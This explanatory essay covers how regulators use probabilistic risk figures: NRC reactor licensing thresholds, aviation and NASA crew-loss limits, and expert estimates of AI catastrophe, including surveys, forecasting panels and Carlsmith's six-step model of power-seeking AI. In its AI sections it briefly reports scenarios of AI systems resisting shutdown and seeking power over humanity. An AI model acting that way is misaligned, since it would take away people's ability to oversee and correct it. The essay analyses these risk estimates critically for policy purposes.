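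### Regulatory Guide 1.174

Plant owners often ask to change the terms of their licences, for example to test some valves less often. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, explains how the staff judge these requests. The change must comply with the regulations or come with a request for an exemption. It must also preserve defence in depth and safety margins, add little or no risk, and allow the owner to monitor its effects. The staff use PRA figures mainly to judge the added risk.

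The staff look at both the increase in core damage frequency and the plant's total.

| Increase in core damage frequency, per year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| None, or a decrease | Meets the guideline on risk |
| Below 10⁻⁶ (Region III) | Considers it without requiring a calculated total, unless there are signs that the total is well above 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ (Region II) | Considers it only if the owner can reasonably show that the total is below 10⁻⁴ |
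| Above 10⁻⁵ (Region I) | Does not normally consider it |

The request must also pass a parallel test for large early releases, which reach the public before people nearby can evacuate. Every figure in that test is ten times lower.

Darker shading on the NRC's charts marks results that need closer technical review and more attention from managers, and the review intensifies as a result approaches a boundary. The staff call the boundaries "intentionally blurry" and the values indicative. An owner whose result is slightly over a boundary can still argue that the model was too pessimistic or left out a benefit. The boundaries are not flexible for changes that owners approve themselves.

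Suppose the owner of a plant with a total core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year requests a change that would add 3 × 10⁻⁶. The increase falls in Region II, so the owner has to show that the total is below 10⁻⁴. The new total would be 5.3 × 10⁻⁵, which passes. If one core-damaging accident in ten caused a large early release, the frequency of such releases would rise by 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and both figures would also pass. The NRC could then approve the change if it met the other requirements. Over twenty years, the change would add about 1 in 17,000 to the chance of core damage.

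The total deserves more scrutiny than the increase in this case. The increase could be three times larger and stay in Region II, but the total is more than half its limit of 10⁻⁴. If the owner had left out earthquakes, and they contributed another 5 × 10⁻⁵, the total would exceed the limit. Even without an omission, if the total is lognormally distributed with a mean of 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ and an error factor of 10, there is a 12% chance that the true frequency exceeds 10⁻⁴.

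Under the guide, the NRC therefore relies on the total only when it has to. Errors in parts of the plant that the change does not affect largely cancel out of the increase, as they did for the repaired pipe welds. For a very small increase, the NRC can usually ignore the total. Several small increases could still add up to a large one, so the staff ask owners to track the cumulative effect. Five requests like the one above would together add 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is in Region I.

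The staff also warn against adding up results for fires, earthquakes and internal failures without considering how realistic each model is. They are more concerned about the resulting bias in importance measures than in mean totals. Here the NRC's guidance contradicts the usual preference for rankings.

### Inspection colours and repair times

The NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* (2024) explains that risk estimates help the agency's inspectors decide where to look. The estimates also help determine how seriously the agency treats what inspectors find. For faults that affect the chance of core damage, the colour the agency assigns to a finding depends on how much the fault added to the plant's core damage frequency, averaged over a year.

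| Colour | Added core damage frequency, per year | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below 10⁻⁶ | Very low |
| White | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Low to moderate |
| Yellow | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | Substantial |
| Red | Above 10⁻⁴ | High |

The owner deals with a green finding through its normal repair programme, while the other colours lead to extra inspections. The figure here is a grade for something that has already happened, not a forecast or a design target.

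Each band spans a factor of ten, so some errors don't change a finding's color, but an error can still move a result near an edge into the next band. In the earlier dispute over a diesel generator that was broken for 30 days, the regulator's estimate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ would make the finding yellow, and the owner's estimate of 6 × 10⁻⁶ would make it white.

Some plants use similar figures to decide how long equipment may stay out of service before the reactor must shut down. Engineers originally set these times by judgement. *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications* (Kee and Johnson, 2016) describes a newer scheme in which the operator adds up the extra risk day by day until it reaches a limit, normally a 10⁻⁵ chance of core damage.

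With one diesel out of service, the three-sequence reactor has an added core damage frequency of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ a year on the regulator's figures, so it reaches the limit after about 12 days. On the owner's figures it would take 50 days. However, the scheme also caps the repair time at 30 days whatever the PRA result, which limits the effect of an overoptimistic model.

### Turning risk into money

The NRC can require whatever is needed for adequate protection, regardless of cost. To require more of an existing plant, it must show that the change would make the plant substantially safer and that the benefit justifies the cost.

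The staff first look at how much a change would reduce core damage frequency, and they regard 10⁻⁴ a year or more as clearly substantial. A plant at the recent American average of 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year could not achieve this even by eliminating all its risk of core damage. The decision for such a plant depends on how the staff treat smaller reductions, for which they also consider how likely the containment is to fail early.

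If a proposal passes, the staff compare its costs and benefits in dollars. In 1983 the NRC adopted a trial value of $1,000 for each person-rem of radiation averted, and it has since raised the figure. (A person-rem is a unit of collective dose, equal to one rem received by one person or a thousandth of a rem by each of a thousand people.) An industry group had equated $100 per person-rem with $1 million per life saved, so by that conversion the NRC's value came to $10 million per life.

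Suppose a requirement would cut core damage frequency by 10⁻⁵ a year at a plant with 30 years left to run. If one core-damaging accident in ten releases radioactivity, and each release gives the public a collective dose of 10 million person-rem, the requirement would avert 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 × 10⁷ × 30 = 300 person-rem. At the 1983 value of $1,000 per person-rem, that is worth $300,000, so the NRC could justify a modification costing $200,000 but not one costing $2 million.

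In cost-benefit analysis, the PRA result has to serve as a forecast, because any error in it carries directly into the dollar figures. In 1980 the advisory committee suggested allowing for such errors by letting owners spend up to twice the expected reduction in economic losses. By 1986 the committee worried that cost-benefit calculations would become the main factor in safety decisions. The commissioners dropped the dollar guideline from the final safety goals, but the staff continued to use cost-benefit analysis when proposing new requirements.

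### One in a billion flight hours

Aviation regulators require any failure condition that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable". Under official guidance in the United States and Europe, this means no more than about one occurrence per billion flight hours.

The figure came from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours from all systems together. They then assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours.

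The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is a design target for each failure condition, not a forecast for the whole aircraft. A design with a thousand such conditions, each at the limit, would have a catastrophic failure once per million hours on average. Nobody can verify the target by flying either, because 95% confidence of meeting it would require 3 billion flight hours without the failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years to fly that many.

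Regulators allow for this by not relying on the calculation alone. They prohibit designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. They also require a more rigorous software development process the worse the consequences of an error would be, rather than asking manufacturers to assign a probability to software errors.

### Limits on the loss of a crew

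After the Columbia accident, NASA issued procedures that required PRA for its crewed programmes. NASA (2004) left each programme to define how much risk was acceptable. If a PRA showed a higher risk, managers had to consider changing the design or operation and bring the risk down.

Boeing and SpaceX developed vehicles to take astronauts to the International Space Station under NASA's commercial crew programme. NASA set the limit at a 1 in 270 chance of losing the crew on a mission of up to 210 days. Before SpaceX's first crewed flight in 2020, NASA estimated the risk at 1 in 276.

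As a forecast, 1 in 276 cannot show that the vehicle met the limit of 1 in 270. The two figures differ by 2%, whereas the 90% interval of the 2009 Shuttle PRA spanned a factor of two, even though the Shuttle had already flown more than a hundred times. Flights provide little evidence either, because twenty flights without a loss would be 93% likely at a risk of 1 in 270 and still 74% likely at the Shuttle's actual loss rate of about 1 in 68.

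The limit works better as a design target. It required the companies to aim for about a third of the risk that NASA calculated for the last Shuttle flights, and it gave their engineers a reason to strengthen the parts that contributed most to the risk. It also gave NASA a common standard for comparing two competing vehicles. That comparison is more reliable than either vehicle's total risk estimate, as long as both PRAs use the same assumptions, such as how much debris is in orbit.

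### Objections to numerical thresholds

A threshold gives owners a reason to refine a model until its result passes. Regulatory Guide 1.174 says that analysts typically need to add detail to a PRA only when a result challenges a decision boundary. Drouin and colleagues include refining the PRA and recalculating the risk among the options for an owner preparing a request. An owner will look for overly cautious assumptions when the result is just above the threshold, but has no reason to look for overly optimistic ones when it is just below.

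Suppose a change would really add 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, twice the upper limit of Region II, and each estimate of that increase has an error factor of 3 and is as likely to be too high as too low. A single estimate would have a 15% chance of falling below the limit. If the owner made three independent estimates and submitted the lowest, the chance would rise to 39%.

Real refinements are not independent draws, and many are corrections. Analysts often begin with pessimistic assumptions to save effort, and removing these makes the PRA more accurate. Kee and Johnson report an industry consensus that fire PRAs substantially overestimate risk. The NRC's main protection is to make owners look for errors in the other direction too. Owners have to identify reasonable alternative assumptions that would push the result towards failure, then test them or explain why they do not apply. This is a good rule,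 but it depends on reviewers knowing which alternatives the owner has left out.

Critics also object that the companies subject to the thresholds calculate the figures themselves. The Union of Concerned Scientists complained in an early report that the NRC made plant owners calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the work. It also objected that the studies ignored the spent fuel pools and called the results overly optimistic. The NRC has since endorsed an industry standard for PRAs, which partly answers the complaint about minimum standards.

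Kee and Johnson, who write mainly from the industry's side, see a conflict between owners and regulators over what the numbers are for. Owners want PRA to save money. Keeping a PRA up to date costs about $1 million a year at a site with two reactors, and a fire PRA can cost more than $6 million. Regulators, in their view, are less interested in how often an accident might happen than in scenarios that the designers may have missed. If so, an owner may spend its money on getting the total accident frequency below a limit when the regulator would learn more from the list of scenarios.

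Thresholds also limit only the quantities they are defined for. The safety goals use yearly averages, so a plant can meet them despite short periods of much higher risk, such as when operators lower the water level during a shutdown. They limit the risk of death but not land contamination. NRC staff noted after Chernobyl that contamination could be a major effect of an accident, and the issue came up again after Fukushima. In 2013 the commissioners chose to update their cost-benefit guidance instead of adding a goal for contamination.

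These objections do not show that regulators would do better without numbers. An engineer who relies on judgement alone also applies a threshold, but one that nobody else can check. The objections are strongest where a small difference in the estimate changes the decision and no other rule limits the damage. They matter much less for the repair-time scheme, which has a 30-day cap, than they would for a licence that depended only on a total just below 10⁻⁴.

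### Rules for new reactor designs

In 1990 the industry was aiming for a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁵ a year in its new reactors. The NRC's commissioners praised this target but refused to make it a requirement.

Many newer reactor designs do not use ordinary water as coolant, and core damage frequency may be a poor measure of their risk. Under guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020, developers plot each group of accident sequences on a chart of frequency against radiation dose. The chart's target line passes through 750 rem at 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. NRC staff caution that the line is not a regulatory limit. Developers also add up the risk from all the sequences and compare the total with the two health objectives of 1986.

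The NRC then considered making those objectives binding. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024) explains that the agency had used risk measures to inform decisions for decades but had never made them a formal requirement. From 2020, staff drafts of new licensing rules, known as Part 53, would have required applicants to show that their plants met the health objectives. An industry group and White's organisation, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, both proposed alternatives. White argues that the requirement would in effect have forced every applicant to produce a detailed PRA, even where another method could show that the plant was safe. The commissioners rejected the requirement.

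The final version of Part 53 took effect on 29 April 2026 as an optional route to a licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that NRC officials named the proposal on health objectives as one of the parts they had changed. Applicants now propose their own risk measures and the levels they intend to meet, the law firm K&L Gates explains in *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026).

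Part 53 still contains a fixed limit on consequences. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes a maximum dose of 25 rem over two hours at the edge of the site's exclusion area. The limit applies to the accidents that a plant's safety systems must be designed to handle. For other accidents, applicants must show defence in depth and an appropriate level of safety using the risk measures.

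The new rules therefore rely more on PRA but abandon the idea of a single numerical limit for all applicants. According to K&L Gates, PRA is central to classifying equipment and to planning for emergencies and security under Part 53, while its role under the older rules is mostly supporting. Each applicant still has a limit to meet, but equal treatment is harder to check. One developer may propose a limit on core damage and another a limit on the risk to a person living nearby. The NRC has to decide whether the two are equally strict, and it has little or no operating experience with many of the designs.

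The older rules may also change. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

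## Single-number estimates of AI catastrophe

A headline AI risk estimate is a single probability quoted for an AI catastrophe, usually without the steps behind it. People in the field often call it "p(doom)". A regulator who doubts a core damage frequency can ask to see the model that produced it, but most of the best-known figures for AI catastrophe have no such model. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), millions of people then discovered that leading AI researchers routinely put odds on that outcome.

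### Personal statements

Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI systems doing what people intend, publicly backed Coxon. He wrote of AI killing all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?*). He judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), so his estimate is mainly about systems that nobody has built yet.

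Hubinger's statement is clearer than most because it specifies an outcome and a deadline. But "above 10%" is only a lower bound, which both 11% and 60% would satisfy. The table lists it with other figures quoted by Axios and by *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a policy proposal.

| Person | Figure | Event as quoted | Time span as quoted |
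|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Next decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | None |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI pioneer | 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | None |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" | None |
| Dario Amodei, in 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |

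Even one person's figure can vary from list to list. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Hinton at 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 10–20% for him and 46% for Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term", but that wording doesn't show whether his estimate had gone up or down.

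The figures in *The AI Risk Spectrum* range from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy. People get onto such a list by being prominent or by saying something striking, so it is not a sample of expert opinion and its average would mean very little.

### Surveys

Survey respondents at least answer the same question. In 2023, researchers asked AI scientists how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the 1,321 people who received this wording gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The estimate is therefore about three times as large if the mean is quoted instead of the median. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports a mean of 14.4% for extinction risk within 100 years from a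 2023 survey of researchers.

Kestin and Soares put nearly the same question to an audience at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares gave a 13-minute talk arguing that advanced AI threatens extinction, and Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes. Eighty-nine people chose one of seven probability ranges both before and after. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although 61% of the audience did not change their answer. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%.

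Before the talk, the audience's median was already about ten times that of the AI scientists. Kestin and Soares mention several possible reasons: people had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, the question now included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. The survey cannot separate these effects.

Before a private meeting in February 2026, 59 people who work on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. The median was 25%, half the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and the extremes were 5% and 95%. Their comments showed that they had interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but thought disempowerment was much more likely and not necessarily bad, while another counted only futures in which few or no human values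 survive.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may revise their answers. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy. Assuming that governments and companies took no new measures, the experts gave the highest average probability, 21.5%, to AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% describes the uncertainty in the panel's average, and individual opinions differed more widely.

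Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) changed the study's definition when it reported that experts put the odds at one in five that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do mass harm "that could kill millions" within five years. Under the study's definition, a financial loss of more than $100 billion would count even if nobody died.

### Forecasting panels

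Forecasting researchers usually define events more precisely. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting contests. In its ninth wave, in May and June 2026, the organisers asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

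| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

These medians hide a lot of disagreement. Across the questions in the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in forecasts to differences between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty.

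The table doesn't give an overall probability either, because that would require the chance of each scenario. The organisers instead asked what share of panellists would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The first report seemed to present this as the chance of rapid progress, but it is a prediction about a vote. An expert certain of slow progress could still expect 23% of colleagues to pick rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute reworded the result after critics objected.

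Earlier exercises had shown that informed people could remain far apart. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters debated and tried to persuade one another. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that the two groups were supposed to converge but did not for most risks. The middle 90% of estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered zero. A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, a ratio of about 170.

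The wording of a question can affect the estimate even more than the choice of group. In the institute's tests with the general public, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% under one phrasing and 1 in 15 million under another.

### The probability of an undefined event

Two probabilities can be compared only if they refer to the same event or to events whose relation is known. Extinction is one way for things to go "really, really badly", so nobody should consider extinction more likely than things going really, really badly. Beyond that, Hubinger's figure and Amodei's cannot be compared. A person who gave extinction a 12% chance and other disasters a further 13% could truthfully make both statements.

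*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that the same problem affects regulation. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but it does not specify which event the probability refers to. The event could be harm from a given interaction with an AI system, which is usually unlikely, or harm from at least one interaction during the year, which is much more likely because many people use the system many times.

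Suppose each interaction has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing harm, and people use the system 50 million times a year. If the interactions are independent, the chance of at least one harm in the year is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^50,000,000, or 99.3%. The same system can therefore be classed as low-risk or high-risk, depending on whether risk is measured per interaction or per year. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever definition puts its product in a lower category. They recommend asking for estimates under several definitions.

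Here a regulator can convert one figure into the other, because both events are well defined and the number of interactions is known. Headline estimates rarely allow this. Hubinger's 10% applies to a decade, while the LEAP experts' 10% applies to the period up to 2100. If the danger were the same every year, 10% per decade would become about 54% by 2100. But many people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated around the arrival of systems more capable than humans, in which case the probabilities for the decade and for the period up to 2100 might be almost the same. Converting one into the other requires a theory of when the catastrophe would happen, which is missing from a percentage alone.

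Different panels can give estimates that are puzzling when compared, even for carefully defined events. In the ninth LEAP wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly 16% by 2031. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave a higher figure, 21.5% by 2030, for a single kind of risk with a threshold of a million deaths, although a higher threshold should make an event less likely. This may be because only Saeri and colleagues counted intangible harms, or the two panels may have had different views.

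### No ranking to fall back on

An engineer who distrusts the total of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ for the three-sequence reactor can still see that the blackout contributes 64% of it and check the failure rate of the diesels. Axios lists several routes to "doom", including people using AI to build biological weapons, AI systems resisting shutdown, and AI improving itself faster than humans can follow. But a reader can't tell how much of Hubinger's 10% comes from each, or which one Hubinger would prevent first. For most headline estimates, readers therefore can't follow the practitioners' advice to trust the ranking more than the total.

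Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find the same gap in the wider literature on catastrophic AI risk. Most of this work describes scenarios in words, and it has few methods for giving them probabilities or comparing their importance. This makes it hard to use for choosing between safety measures. (Some researchers do build estimates from explicit steps.)

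The study by Saeri and colleagues is a partial exception because it has a ranking but no total. The table lists the five risks that the experts rated most severe on average. Its last column is for a scenario in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

| Risk | Severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | With mitigation |
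|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The severity scores are too close to establish an order, and the ranking depends on the measure used. The experts put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, at about 17%. That is well above their estimate for false information, but misalignment is not among the top five risks by severity. Excessive reliance on AI ranked twentieth by severity but eighth when all the experts named their three greatest concerns. As with the two importance measures for a reactor, anyone who cites the ranking has to specify the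 measure.

The experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise, so a comparison between two risks is partly a comparison between two groups of experts. If one group is more pessimistic than the other, the resulting error does not cancel out when the risks are compared.

A reader also cannot add up the list to get a total. Accident sequences in a PRA are supposed to be separate, but an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If the catastrophes overlapped completely, the chance would equal the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn readers not to infer a high one.

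### Comparisons over time and between groups

A comparison of estimates, like a ranking, can be more informative than the estimates themselves because shared biases largely cancel. If the same people answer the same question twice, for example, their habitual optimism or pessimism affects both answers.

The slow and rapid scenarios in the ninth LEAP wave come close to this. An expert who overestimates the danger tenfold in both would still get the ratio right. So the fivefold ratio is better evidence that experts think speed matters than the 10% figure is evidence of the actual danger. However, the rapid scenario is much further from anything the experts have seen, so they probably make larger errors there and may not make the same ones in the slow scenario. The ratio is fivefold only for the later dates; for 2030 it is 12.5.

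Saeri and colleagues made a similar comparison, and the experts expected mitigation to help with all 24 risks. But the researchers did not specify the mitigation, so different experts may have imagined different policies, which makes the size of the reduction hard to interpret.

Comparisons over time work best with a fixed panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing, anchoring and biased selection of participants as persistent problems with expert surveys, and suggests that questioning one panel repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise. The LEAP organisers did this with a question about AI's overall effect on society by 2040, using a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers 264 experts and superforecasters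 gave nine months apart. The average rose by 0.20 levels among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters.

That is decent evidence of a modest shift, though most people's forecasts barely changed. About 40 people raised their forecast by more than one level, and about 29 lowered it by more than one level. If rises and falls had been equally likely, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in five.

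People can change their beliefs without new evidence about the world. After the talk at Harvard, 60% of those who had heard only a little about the topic gave a higher probability, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower probability and none gave a higher one. The comparison measures how persuasive the hour-long event was for newcomers. Estimates in national polls could also rise after a month of news about a resignation, even if the danger hadn't changed.

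Organisers can also build in differences between groups. The 22 people in the adversarial collaboration were chosen because they disagreed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% was to be expected. The 2026 LEAP wave offers a more informative comparison. Superforecasters, who made up most of the sceptical group in the collaboration, gave a higher probability than experts for the smaller harm in that wave, 70% against 62%. These were different people answering in different years, but the contrast suggests a distinction that neither group's headline figure shows. Superforecasters seem to doubt that harm from AI would grow into an existential catastrophe, but not that AI will cause serious harm.

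### The dispute over policy

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses headline estimates as part of its case for coordination between governments and companies worldwide. It quotes Bengio's 20%, Amodei's 10–25%, and a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These figures support the claim that many informed people are worried, but they can't be combined into an estimate of how likely the catastrophe is because each refers to a different event.

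Critics consider such figures too weak a basis for decisions of this size. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He argues that existing systems improve only parts of themselves, towards objectives that people supply, and that nobody has shown how this could become a self-sustaining explosion of intelligence. He also objects to sweeping predictions made with "unwarranted certainty".

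This is a fair challenge to anyone who says 99.9%. It is weaker against Hubinger's figure, which allows a large chance that nothing of the kind happens. Doubts about self-improvement also do not rule out other dangers, such as people using AI to make biological weapons.

A more general objection is that nobody can test the figures. Reactor analysts had failure data for many components and, eventually, a few core melts to compare with their overall estimates. Forecasters can build up a record on questions that resolve within a few years, but no one has a record of predicting human extinction, and skill at short-term questions may not carry over to it. An official who relies on a headline estimate is trusting the person who gave it. Published estimates range from 0.01% to 99.9%, so the official can also find one to support almost any policy.

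Defenders reply that people must still make decisions without an objective probability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* accepts that the estimates are subjective but treats them as important inputs to policy, particularly since some come from people who built the systems. Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Axios likewise observes that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane or a nuclear reactor, though inside an AI company 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Spread evenly over ten years, Hubinger's figure is about 1% a year. That is a hundred times the NRC's guideline for core damage, which is a far less serious event. Like the comparison with meteorites in the WASH-1400 Executive Summary, this compares figures that people obtained in very different ways.

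Defenders of single-number estimates mainly argue that every decision implies a probability. Suppose officials are considering a measure that would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 1% of its present level. They value the loss at $8,000 trillion, or $1 million for each of 8 billion people. The most they should pay for the measure is $80 trillion multiplied by the present probability of the catastrophe.

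| Probability of catastrophe | Who gave it | Most the measure is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Concerned group, adversarial collaboration | $16 trillion |
| 0.12% | Sceptical group, adversarial collaboration | $96 billion |
| 0.01% | Upper limit of LeCun's estimate | $8 billion |

On these assumptions, officials who reject a measure costing $50 billion are acting as though the probability were below about 0.06%, even if they have never named a figure. Both groups in the collaboration should support the measure, although their estimates differ by a factor of about 170, so a wide range can justify some measures. A measure costing $5 trillion, as a long halt to AI development might, would be worthwhile only on the concerned group's figure. LeCun would reject even the $50 billion measure.

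The calculation also depends on how much the measure would reduce the risk, which no headline estimate includes. If the reduction were one ten-thousandth instead of one hundredth, every value in the table would fall a hundredfold, and the sceptical group should no longer pay $50 billion. A reactor owner can estimate this reduction by changing one input and running the PRA again. Officials with only a headline estimate have to guess the reduction, even if they all agree on the probability of catastrophe.

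## AI risk models built from separate steps

A few AI risk estimates are built from explicit steps. These estimates range from one person's chain of six probabilities to simulations of attacks on businesses.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known early example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). It considers AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend and seek power over people because power helps with almost any goal. It splits the claim that this will lead to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier steps have happened.

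| Step | Probability | Running product | Factor by which the total rises if the step is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Powerful AI systems that plan and understand their situation become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 1.5 |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% | 1.25 |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% | 2.5 |
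| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 1.5 |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 2.5 |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 1.05 |

Carlsmith rounded the product to 5% and called it "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10%.

Small changes at each step can change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five steps raises the total to 12%, and subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could say with confidence whether the probability of the third step should be 30%, 40% or 50%, yet uncertainty of that size in each of the five allows totals that differ by a factor of almost seven.

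The chain also can't rank the steps by their share of the risk. Every step has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 100%, because the catastrophe in this model needs all six, so halving any one probability halves the total. A reactor PRA can rank contributors this way because it has many sequences. The last column gives each step's risk achievement worth, which is highest for steps 3 and 5. To choose between research on step 3 and preparations for step 5, a funder would still have to know which probability is easier to lower, and the model doesn't include that.

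Some reviewers thought the form of the argument made the total too low. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that the steps describe how to avoid a catastrophe instead of how to reach a state of lasting safety, and mentions a similar complaint by Nate Soares. The choice matters because a long chain of uncertain steps tends to make the final outcome look unlikely, whether that outcome is catastrophe or safety. For example, if safety requires six things to go right, each with a 90% chance if the earlier ones have, the chance of failure is 47%.

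Carlsmith accepted that this was a real worry, but replied in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that not splitting a claim into steps is also risky, since people may overlook how many things must happen for it to be true. He had added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer steps, and in a form that led to safety instead of catastrophe.

People's estimates of a risk can also depend on whether they estimate it directly or step by step. *Superforecasting the premises* reports that superforecasters who considered the same argument gave a 1% chance of catastrophe when asked directly. Multiplying their median answers for the six steps gives about 0.2%. Part of the gap may arise because the product of medians need not equal the median of the products. The forecasters may also have failed to assume, at each step, that all the earlier steps had happened.

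### From benchmark scores to yearly damage

Researchers at SaferAI have since developed a method much closer to a PRA. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) mainly addresses misuse, in which people use AI to do harm. The researchers developed the method by applying it to cyberattacks.

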